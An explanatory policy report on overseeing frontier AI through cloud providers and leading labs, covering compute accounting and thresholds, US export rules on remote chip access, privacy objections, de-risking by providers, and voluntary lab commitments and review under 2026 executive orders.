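# Governing frontier AI through cloud providers and leading labs: legitimacy, excluded critics and alternatives

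## What the intermediaries are and how oversight came to run through them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Governments want to know who is building these models, how dangerous they are and who can use them, but they leave companies to find out much of this. Cloud providers, which own data centers and rent out computing power, check who their customers are. The labs that develop the models test their own products and decide who may use the strongest ones. Scholars of regulation call a body in this position a regulatory intermediary, meaning that it stands between a regulator and the regulated party and does part of the regulator's work.

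### From chip to user

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run a model. Training is the long calculation that produces the model, and inference is running the finished model each time someone sends it a request. Both take place in data centers that house tens of thousands of specialized chips. These centers are so expensive to build that labs often rent computing capacity instead, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A chip designer such as Nvidia sells chips to a company that owns data centers, and that company rents capacity to a lab. The lab trains a model and offers it to users, who may be people typing into a chat window or firms that build the model into their own products.

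Few companies occupy the upper links of this chain. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All but Meta are major cloud companies. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A government that can instruct those five American cloud providers can therefore reach two of the leading labs without dealing with either directly.

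Much of what runs in those data centers, though, is not the labs' work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-funded labs together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. A provider that has to watch for frontier training must therefore distinguish it from many other workloads.

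Some companies operate at more than one link in the chain. Google designs chips, owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents some of it to Anthropic and trains Gemini on some of the rest. The labs inside Google and Meta presumably run mostly on their parents' chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute themselves. To address this, Heim and colleagues proposed treating a company's use of its own data centers like any customer's, so that no company could avoid a check by calling the work internal. This would formally cover internal work, but the company would still be checking itself.

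### Regulator, intermediary, target

In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) add a third party to the usual picture of regulation, in which one party makes a rule and another must follow it. Their model, known as RIT, consists of a regulator, a target whose behavior the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary, which is any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. The intermediary can be a company, a charity, a government agency or even a state. It need not be formally appointed, because a regulator may write a rule expecting someone else to monitor compliance. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) uses the same definition in a proposal for governing AI.

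A regulator delegates because the intermediary has something that the regulator lacks or could obtain only at greater cost. Often this is access. Abbott and colleagues' companion article, *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017), gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has too few inspectors to look at all imported food. The agency engages private auditors to monitor imports and lets other private bodies accredit those auditors. A regulator may also need expertise, since somebody has to translate a broad rule into instructions that an engineer or an accountant can follow. Monitoring requires both access and expertise, and an intermediary that monitors may also punish, for instance by withdrawing a certificate. Abbott and colleagues add two more assets, independence and legitimacy, which a regulator may borrow from a body that the public trusts more than it trusts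 the state.

The intermediary also learns where a rule is vague or unworkable and tells the regulator, which gives the intermediary influence over the next version. This is one route to capture, where a regulator or intermediary comes to favour the interests of those it should oversee.

States commonly regulate through private intermediaries such as airlines and banks. They require airlines to keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. International standards against money laundering require banks to establish their customers' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit transfers. The banks' duty is called a know-your-customer check, and proposals for cloud providers borrow both the term and the idea.

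### Where cloud providers and labs fit

A cloud provider fits the model well. The state is the regulator, the lab is the target, and the provider is the intermediary, which has a contract with the lab, holds its billing records and can cut off its access to computing power. Heim and colleagues assign the provider four functions (securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules) and think it could do much of this with data it already collects. From billing and basic technical data, a provider can probably distinguish a large training run from large-scale inference and measure how much compute each uses. It cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the lab ran a particular safety test, unless it examines the customer's code.

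Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it outside the provider's premises. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, concludes that oversight through intermediaries is necessary but, for this reason, insufficient. The paper also raises a privacy concern, because monitoring inference query by query means watching what individual people ask, rather than watching a company train a model.

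The lab is an odder case because it has more than one role. It is an intermediary in the plain sense when it deals with its users, because the state wants to prevent dangerous uses, the user is the target, and the lab decides who gets access. This power is most visible when a lab gives a model only to selected users, a practice called restricted release, as Anthropic has done since April 2026 in its Project Glasswing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued that June, provides for developers and the government to select together the "trusted partners" who receive a powerful model early.

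When a lab oversees its own models, however, it is both the target and the inspector. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the developer as creator and primary assessor of the same technology. The RIT model allows such overlaps, and Abbott and colleagues discuss industry associations made up of the regulated firms. But they also hold that a monitor is credible only if it is independent of the target. By that standard, a lab can act as an intermediary for its users' conduct but not for its own. The White House accord of September 2026 asks each signatory to engage an external auditor, which is an attempt to restore the missing third party.

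Labs also help shape the terms. At the White House in August 2026, leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of new models, and the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework.

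### Why governments took this route

The practical case for oversight through intermediaries is that only a few firms can afford to train a frontier model, and they need physical chips in large buildings, which are easier to find and count than software or ideas. Heim and colleagues point out that one provider usually serves several AI firms, so a duty placed on the provider covers them all. They add that the volume of a customer's usage already distinguishes a possible frontier developer from a small business. Banks do comparable work monitoring their customers, and that system involves far more institutions.

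The expertise is in the companies. Kim (2026), in *Nobody's Blueprint*, contrasts AI with the early internet, for which a US defense agency set the research agenda and federal bodies defined the protocols. Private firms built the large language models with private capital, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024. As a result, the state has trouble seeing where the technology is heading. This explains why a government would ask a lab to do the testing and why it would struggle to judge the result. Heim and colleagues also warn that labs have growing incentives to obscure what they report. Kim adds that the labs do not fully understand their models' capabilities either, so a government cannot get all the knowledge it needs from them.

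Legislation is slow by comparison. A statute that singles out frontier models must define which models count, commonly by a training-compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the frontier keeps moving, and that even an adjustable threshold has trouble with a change in training method. Its example is the "reasoning" model, which labs make by giving an already trained model a large further round of training by trial and reward.

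In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. US export law already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the department had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the rules. It supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then issued the rule under the existing statute, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Suppliers and data centers now have to ask who the end customers are. Slow legislation is a reason to delegate oversight, but an agency is as much a candidate for that role as a company.

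Washington's heavy reliance on companies is partly a political choice. The June 2026 order begins with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and one clause bars reading its review scheme as authorizing mandatory licensing. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that a draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release, while the signed version allows 30. When President Trump signed the September accord, he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

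Other technologies suggest that the government had more room to act than this. Kim's example is genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety, without trying to match the biotechnology companies' research. A designer should also consider how hard a delegation may be to reverse. Kruck (2017) uses the RIT model to explain how credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade borrowers, gained arguably excessive power and why that power has persisted.

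### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

These are mainly American federal measures, with a few steps that companies took on their own. The chip-access rule is the only one listed that still places a legal duty on companies.

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House to test models before release and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
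- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies, Nvidia and Palantir among them, made the same promises, Akin Gump reported.
- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when they trained highly capable models, as Heim and colleagues describe.
- Early 2024: The Commerce Department proposed a rule to put that customer check into effect.
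- 26 July 2024: Apple joined the voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).
- 13 January 2025: The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
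- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule and warned suppliers about data centers that train models for Chinese companies, Mondaq reported.
- 25 November 2025: An update to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by independent experts, counted 12 companies that had published their own frontier safety frameworks that year, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).
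- April 2026: Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, and the company went on to expand early access through Project Glasswing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department center evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.
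- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary review before release and a classified test for which models qualify, as the White House text provides.
- 4 August 2026: Leading companies accepted the unpublished review framework at the White House, Nolan reported.
- 29 September 2026: The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine.
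- 4 October 2026: President Trump announced a federal AI task force, with no stated role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.
- 19 November 2026: The chip-access rule brought in licenses for remote access to large amounts of compute, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
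- 3 December 2026: The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### What a judge of such an arrangement has to ask

A useful account of oversight names the company or office that makes each check, and establishes what it can see and who pays it. It also identifies the checker's authority, because a statute, an agency's rule, a contract and a signed accord give the checker different standing and leave a refused customer with different ways to complain. Some groups have no say. Nolan found that smaller and open-source labs worried about the August framework's effect on their market, and neither they nor the public could read it. As an alternative, a government might give the check to a public body, or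 keep the company in place and bind it to stricter terms.

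## Giving checks to cloud providers

The four functions that Heim and colleagues assign to cloud providers require different amounts of knowledge. A provider can shut off a customer's account without knowing anything about the model on its machines, but it would have to look at the customer's code to confirm that the customer ran a particular safety test. A regulator that gives providers all four functions together will therefore get some of them done well and others hardly at all.

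### The four functions

Securing means protecting the model and everything needed to rebuild it from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update firmware, keep customers' work separate and run firewalls. Customers are responsible for their own applications, staff and access permissions, and the provider can see little of how well they manage them. Heim and colleagues think this division of labor stops most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group. They suggest that regulators set a higher standard for any facility capable of frontier training, as US rules already do for data centers that hold health records or defense data.

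Record keeping requires the least new work, because a provider needs most of the records for billing. It has the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and it knows which chips the customer rented and for how many hours. Under the proposal, a law would require the provider to keep the relevant records, which would stay confidential unless an investigation or a court case required them. After an accident, the records would help identify the company that trained the model responsible. In aggregate, they would also show a government where computing power is going, though not what customers make with it.

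In verification, the provider actively checks who the customer is and what kind of job they are running, estimates how many operations the job has used and, in the most ambitious version, confirms details such as the training data or a test result. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what data providers hold for these tasks.

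| Data | What it helps to establish | Does the provider hold it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it, yes |
| Chips rented and hours of use | Type and size of the job | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Type and size of the job | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
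| How busy each chip and its memory are | Type and size of the job | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, data and training settings | What the model is and how the customer trained or tested it | No | The provider has nothing to check |

Frontier training leaves a recognizable trace. Tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant load, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. Researchers have built software to recognize such traces. On an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt it would do as well in a commercial data center, since the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

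Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider is running 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of the frontier jobs and 5 percent of the others. It will correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about fifty, so about five out of six reports to the regulator will concern a customer who did nothing reportable. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider ask customers to declare what they are running, use the software to check the declarations, and assign staff to the doubtful cases.

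The check in the last row of the table is the hardest because providers promise not to look at customers' code and data, and they design their systems accordingly. A technique called confidential computing might one day solve this problem. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, in which a customer could prove one fact about a job, such as that it ran a certain test, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in a working data center. Until somebody does, a provider asked to confirm a lab's safety testing can only pass on what the lab tells it.

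A provider can easily enforce rules against a whole account because it controls the hardware. It can revoke access, slow a job down, or withhold chips until the lab proves it has notified the government of a large training run. Switching off one dangerous model while leaving the customer's other work alone is harder, because the provider cannot tell which job contains the model. Heim and colleagues also want to keep enforcement separate from verification. The police may have grounds for a cut-off that the provider knows nothing about, and a violation the provider finds may deserve a fine rather than a shutdown.

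### Counting operations

Heim and colleagues call the estimate of a customer's total use "compute accounting". The simplest version multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

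A customer running 20,000 chips at 40 percent utilization, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 8 × 10^18, operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total would be about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the training-compute threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. If the customer left the same cluster running, it would pass the threshold after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, in total.

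The provider can get the number of chips, their type and the hours used from its bills, but it has to measure or assume their utilization, which can determine whether a job crosses the threshold. At full utilization, the same cluster would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and cross the threshold on day 58. The 90-day job would exceed the threshold at any utilization above about 64 percent. Counters inside the chips, power consumption and traffic between machines can help narrow the range of possible utilization.

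The number of chips needed to reach a compute threshold also depends on the assumed speed of each chip. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34 percent utilization, which implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. At a peak of 10^15, about 38,000 chips would be enough. A regulator that writes a threshold into law should specify the speed and utilization that providers must assume, or two honest providers will report the same customer differently.

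The total number of operations is only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, since the customer may have used the chips to train several small models or to serve its users. A provider therefore needs to know the type of job as well as its size. It also needs to know how fast the customer is computing. A customer who trains for 80 days with one provider and then moves the half-finished model to another stays under 10^26 operations at both, but each provider can see that the customer is using 8 × 10^18 operations per second, which few customers do.

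Executive Order 14110 also required owners to report any cluster with fast internal connections and a peak above 10^20 operations per second. The cluster in the example peaks at 2 × 10^19, a fifth of that, so its owner would not have to report it even though it could produce a reportable model in five months.

### Where thresholds fail

A threshold works only if the models that worry the regulator lie above it. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published training figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that give strong reason to doubt that those models do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Some of the models below 10^26 pushed the frontier forward.

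In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, adds that, according to a clarification from Anthropic, the figure covers later rounds of training as well as the first. The commenter thinks this weakens any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters, because a developer with the right algorithms might do dangerous work on a small one. Another user points out in a reply that Anthropic's claim covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest may still have exceeded 10^26. This correction is fair, but even if the largest models did exceed the threshold, most would still fall below it.

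When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says a 10^26 cutoff can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders cannot check this because labs keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons.

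The lower figure would require the provider to examine more customers. The 20,000-chip cluster would reach 10^25 operations in two weeks, but a 2,000-chip cluster, which many more customers can afford, would reach it in 145 days. This weakens the case for using cloud providers, which rested partly on there being so few customers to examine. The lower figure may also become outdated. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

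Other measures of training have similar problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. For example, IT之家 reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before it stopped the more capable o3. A cloud provider also could not apply such a limit on its own, because the loss is calculated inside the customer's job. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and auditors stationed inside the lab, but these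 depend on the lab's cooperation.

A customer can also get around a sound threshold by dividing the work among providers. Money launderers do something similar, called structuring, when they break a large deposit into several small ones to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that if the threshold sits just above existing models, and the next generation needs ten times the compute, a lab would have to spread its training over more than ten providers to hide it, and hardly that many have enough chips. The argument was reasonable then, but it assumes that each generation needs far more compute than the last. A lab that can train a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't need to split its training. Where splitting is still worthwhile, providers would have to compare records to detect it, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and antitrust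 law.

Labs that own their data centers are even harder to oversee, because they report on themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspection, protection for whistleblowers and rules like those for corporations that run their own banks. They see a similar temptation to collude when a provider is a lab's close partner, as several are through their investments.

### Executive Order 14110 and the draft customer rule

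Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, to require American labs to report their own large training runs. Its power over cloud providers came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, so providers had to report only on foreign customers. Providers did not check what American labs told the government. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed extending the customer check to American labs, which they thought would probably require new legislation.

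A draft rule published by the Commerce Department on 29 January 2024 would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. According to Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, a provider that learned that a foreign customer's work could produce a large model with dangerous capabilities would have fifteen days to tell the department who the customer was, how much compute the training would take, when it would start and end, and how the customer was protecting the model's weights. The department could also order providers to cut off a customer, or all customers in a country, where it found a pattern of malicious hacking. Providers would have 180 days to comply, and the order would lapse after 365 days unless the department extended it.

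The draft was vague about what would trigger a report. The only number it gave was a model size of "at least tens of billions of parameters" (weights). Otherwise the duty depended on what the model would be able to do, and *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) points out that the draft left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how to determine that. A provider can count the chips a customer uses, but it can't tell from billing records what a model will be able to do. Fist adds that a foreign customer who can afford frontier training can also pay for false papers and shell companies, and that a French lab may not want an American cloud company to track what it is building, since that company is often a direct competitor.

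A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security criticized the plan to identify every foreign customer, however small. It thought the plan would do little against hackers and would hurt American providers abroad. Heim and colleagues, who report this criticism, would limit the check to customers who rent enough compute for frontier work.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The revocation did not automatically end the draft, which also relied on an order that Trump had signed in 2021 about foreign hackers' use of cloud services. But Lu still described it as a draft in the fall of 2025, and the department's next rule on cloud computing took a different legal route and did not complete it, so the proposal is not binding.

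### The 2026 rule on remote chip access

The next rule dealt with Chinese companies that rent time in other countries on the most advanced American chips, which they cannot lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of AI chips by the middle of the decade. The remote access rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

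Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. TPP is the measure of chip power in US export rules, calculated as a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

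An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay under the 12,000,000 limit and 758 exceed it, which agrees with National Law Review's figure. With Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed it.

This is a small amount by the standards of frontier training. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, the speed in the earlier example. At 40 percent utilization, 758 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit is also less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each customer buy in a year without a license. However, the export rule applies to the capacity a customer can access, whatever the customer does with it, while a training threshold applies to the operations used to train one model.

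Under the rule, foreign data centers check their customers, and chip suppliers oversee those checks. A supplier is to obtain the data center's records, which must show whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. The bureau says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

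According to WilmerHale, the rule covers anyone who possesses the hardware, including data center operators that had no part in importing it. An operator that later starts serving the listed companies above the limit needs authorization. One that was already serving them must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue.

As an exception, no license is necessary if the data center provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks items such as products in an online shop or videos in a feed, and the exporter reports the arrangement to the bureau. The system must do nothing else, and software that generates new content does not qualify. A Chinese video platform can therefore rent chips abroad without a license to recommend videos to its users, but above the limit it needs a license to train a chatbot on those chips.

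The bureau issued this as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to a second article in National Law Review (2026).

The rule targets access to computing power by China and the other listed countries, not the safety of models. It doesn't test what a model can do or require anyone to report a training run. An American lab can train any model on any number of chips in Virginia without triggering the rule, while a Chinese company that wants a thousand H100s in Malaysia to screen drug candidates faces the licensing requirement. National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A designer of checks for cloud providers could still borrow parts of the rule, particularly the ownership check and the presumption against a data center that refuses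 to answer. The rule also partly addresses a concern of Heim and colleagues, that customers would move to countries with looser rules, because the duty follows the chips wherever they go.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau control goods, software and technology that leave the country. A company that rents out computing time sends none of these to its customer, as the bureau used to advise. The rule therefore treats a change in a chip's use, from a permitted purpose to a forbidden one, as a "transfer" of the chip. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the statute supports all of this. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the bureau had backed to extend its powers, has not become law.

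The bureau has also said that part of the prohibition dates from 2023, when it barred exports of advanced chips "for" a Chinese company. It now interprets this to include chips in another country if a Chinese company uses more than half of the data center's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Firms that relied on the bureau's earlier advice have clear reason to object. If a court agreed with them, it could narrow the rule, so a customer check would be more likely to last if it were written into a statute.

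### Privacy and compelled monitoring

The civil-liberties objection concerns the customer data a provider might have to inspect. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider cannot read it. Lu argues that forced government access to this data would raise problems under two parts of the US Constitution.

The first is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrain private companies, but a court may treat a provider as the government's agent if it monitors customers only because the state requires it. The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. American courts have held that people lose some protection for information they hand to a third party, which weakens a customer's claim to privacy over billing records and hours of use. Lu thinks customers can still claim privacy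 over encrypted content, since encrypting it is a step to keep the provider out.

The provider itself could bring a claim under the First Amendment, which protects speech. If computer code is speech, an order to write a decryption tool compels the company to speak, possibly against its promises to customers. An order to disclose routine figures is probably lawful, but it is less clear that the provider can be ordered to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous, because it would have to voice an opinion.

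Heim and colleagues had addressed the privacy problem a year earlier. They argued that the data providers already hold are enough, so nobody has to open the customer's files, and they rejected routine access to code and data as unacceptable. The customers are also a few large companies, and privacy law protects people more strictly than firms.

The two works hardly disagree about hours and chips. They disagree about what happens when a regulator wants to know more, as the 2024 draft did when it tied reports to a model's capabilities. Kaplan's disclosure makes that more likely. If the number of operations becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do, a regulator that relies on cloud providers will want them to inspect their customers' workloads, where Lu's objections are strongest and the technical means are weakest. The 2026 rule avoids encrypted content by covering who owns the customer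 instead. That is still intrusive, because the customer has to disclose its ownership to a supplier it may never have dealt with.

### Why providers may refuse lawful customers

A provider risks a penalty if it serves a forbidden customer, but loses only the fee if it turns away a lawful one. If the fee is small or the customer is hard to investigate, refusing is the sensible business decision, even when the customer has probably done nothing wrong.

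Banks have faced the same choice for decades under anti-money-laundering rules. The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimated from a survey that 80 percent of banks along the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered at high risk of money laundering, because those customers drew heavier regulatory scrutiny. Many of the accounts that banks closed had shown suspicious activity, so the figure does not measure wrongful refusals, but it does show that banks respond to the scrutiny a type of customer attracts, whatever the individual customer has done. The region has many lawful businesses that handle cash and trade across the border, and on paper these resemble the businesses a launderer would use.

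The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) describes how banks drop whole categories of customers instead of assessing each customer individually. Small money transmitters, charities that work in dangerous countries and foreign banks with little business to offer are affected most. The Treasury found that profitability was the main factor. A thorough check costs about as much for a small account as for a large one, and the small account may not bring in enough revenue to cover it.

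Cloud providers should have more reason than banks to keep a large customer, because one that rents 20,000 chips is worth a great deal of money. The risk of being refused is greater for a start-up in Singapore or a university group in Brazil that rents a few dozen chips and has an investor whose own owners are hard to trace. The 2026 rule increases that risk, because the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to the total that all the listed companies receive at a data center or a linked group of centers. Several small customers with Chinese parents can together take the operator over the limit, so it has a reason to refuse each of them, as well as any customer that cannot prove it has no Chinese parent.

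The classification software would have a similar effect if regulators punished missed cases and ignored false alarms. To prevent this, regulators could also penalize careless refusals or require providers not to discriminate among customers. Heim and colleagues would let customers appeal and correct the fault before a cut-off became permanent. Under the 2026 rule, the supplier or the data center applies for the license, so a customer who needs one must first persuade one of those companies to apply.

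## Giving checks to the labs themselves

A cloud provider can count a customer's chips, but the lab is much better placed to find out what the finished model can do, because it has the weights, the training records and staff who know how to test for dangerous abilities. Since 2023 two American administrations have asked labs to check their own models, relying mainly on the labs' promises to do so.

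### The commitments of 2023

Companies made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks, guard unreleased weights, reward people who reported flaws, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The other commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, research on harm to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

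Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted at the time that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

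The scores show that, almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders who read hundreds of documents often could not tell whether a company had kept its promises. A zero does not prove that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and labs have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models at all. A high score also doesn't show that the promises changed a company's behavior. Wang and colleagues blame the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor the companies or inform the public. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as compliance, and that companies report publicly on their actions, for example after six months.

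### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up a review for one danger, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Testing capabilities avoids the main weakness of a training-compute threshold, which can miss a model that is good at hacking but was trained efficiently. But a model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

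A lab then chooses whether to take part. If it does, it can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If the model is covered, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the lab's secrets. The order counts those days back from the date the lab plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* describes them as 30 days before public release. If a lab starts with a restricted release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, the public might get the model months after the government's access ended, and the order doesn't provide for the government to examine it again.

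The lab and the government also select the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, so that a bank or a power company, for example, can repair its systems before attackers have a comparable model. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that an administration could use the choice of partners against companies it had a conflict with, Tom's Hardware reported. He had some grounds for concern, because the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared. The label barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic had sued.

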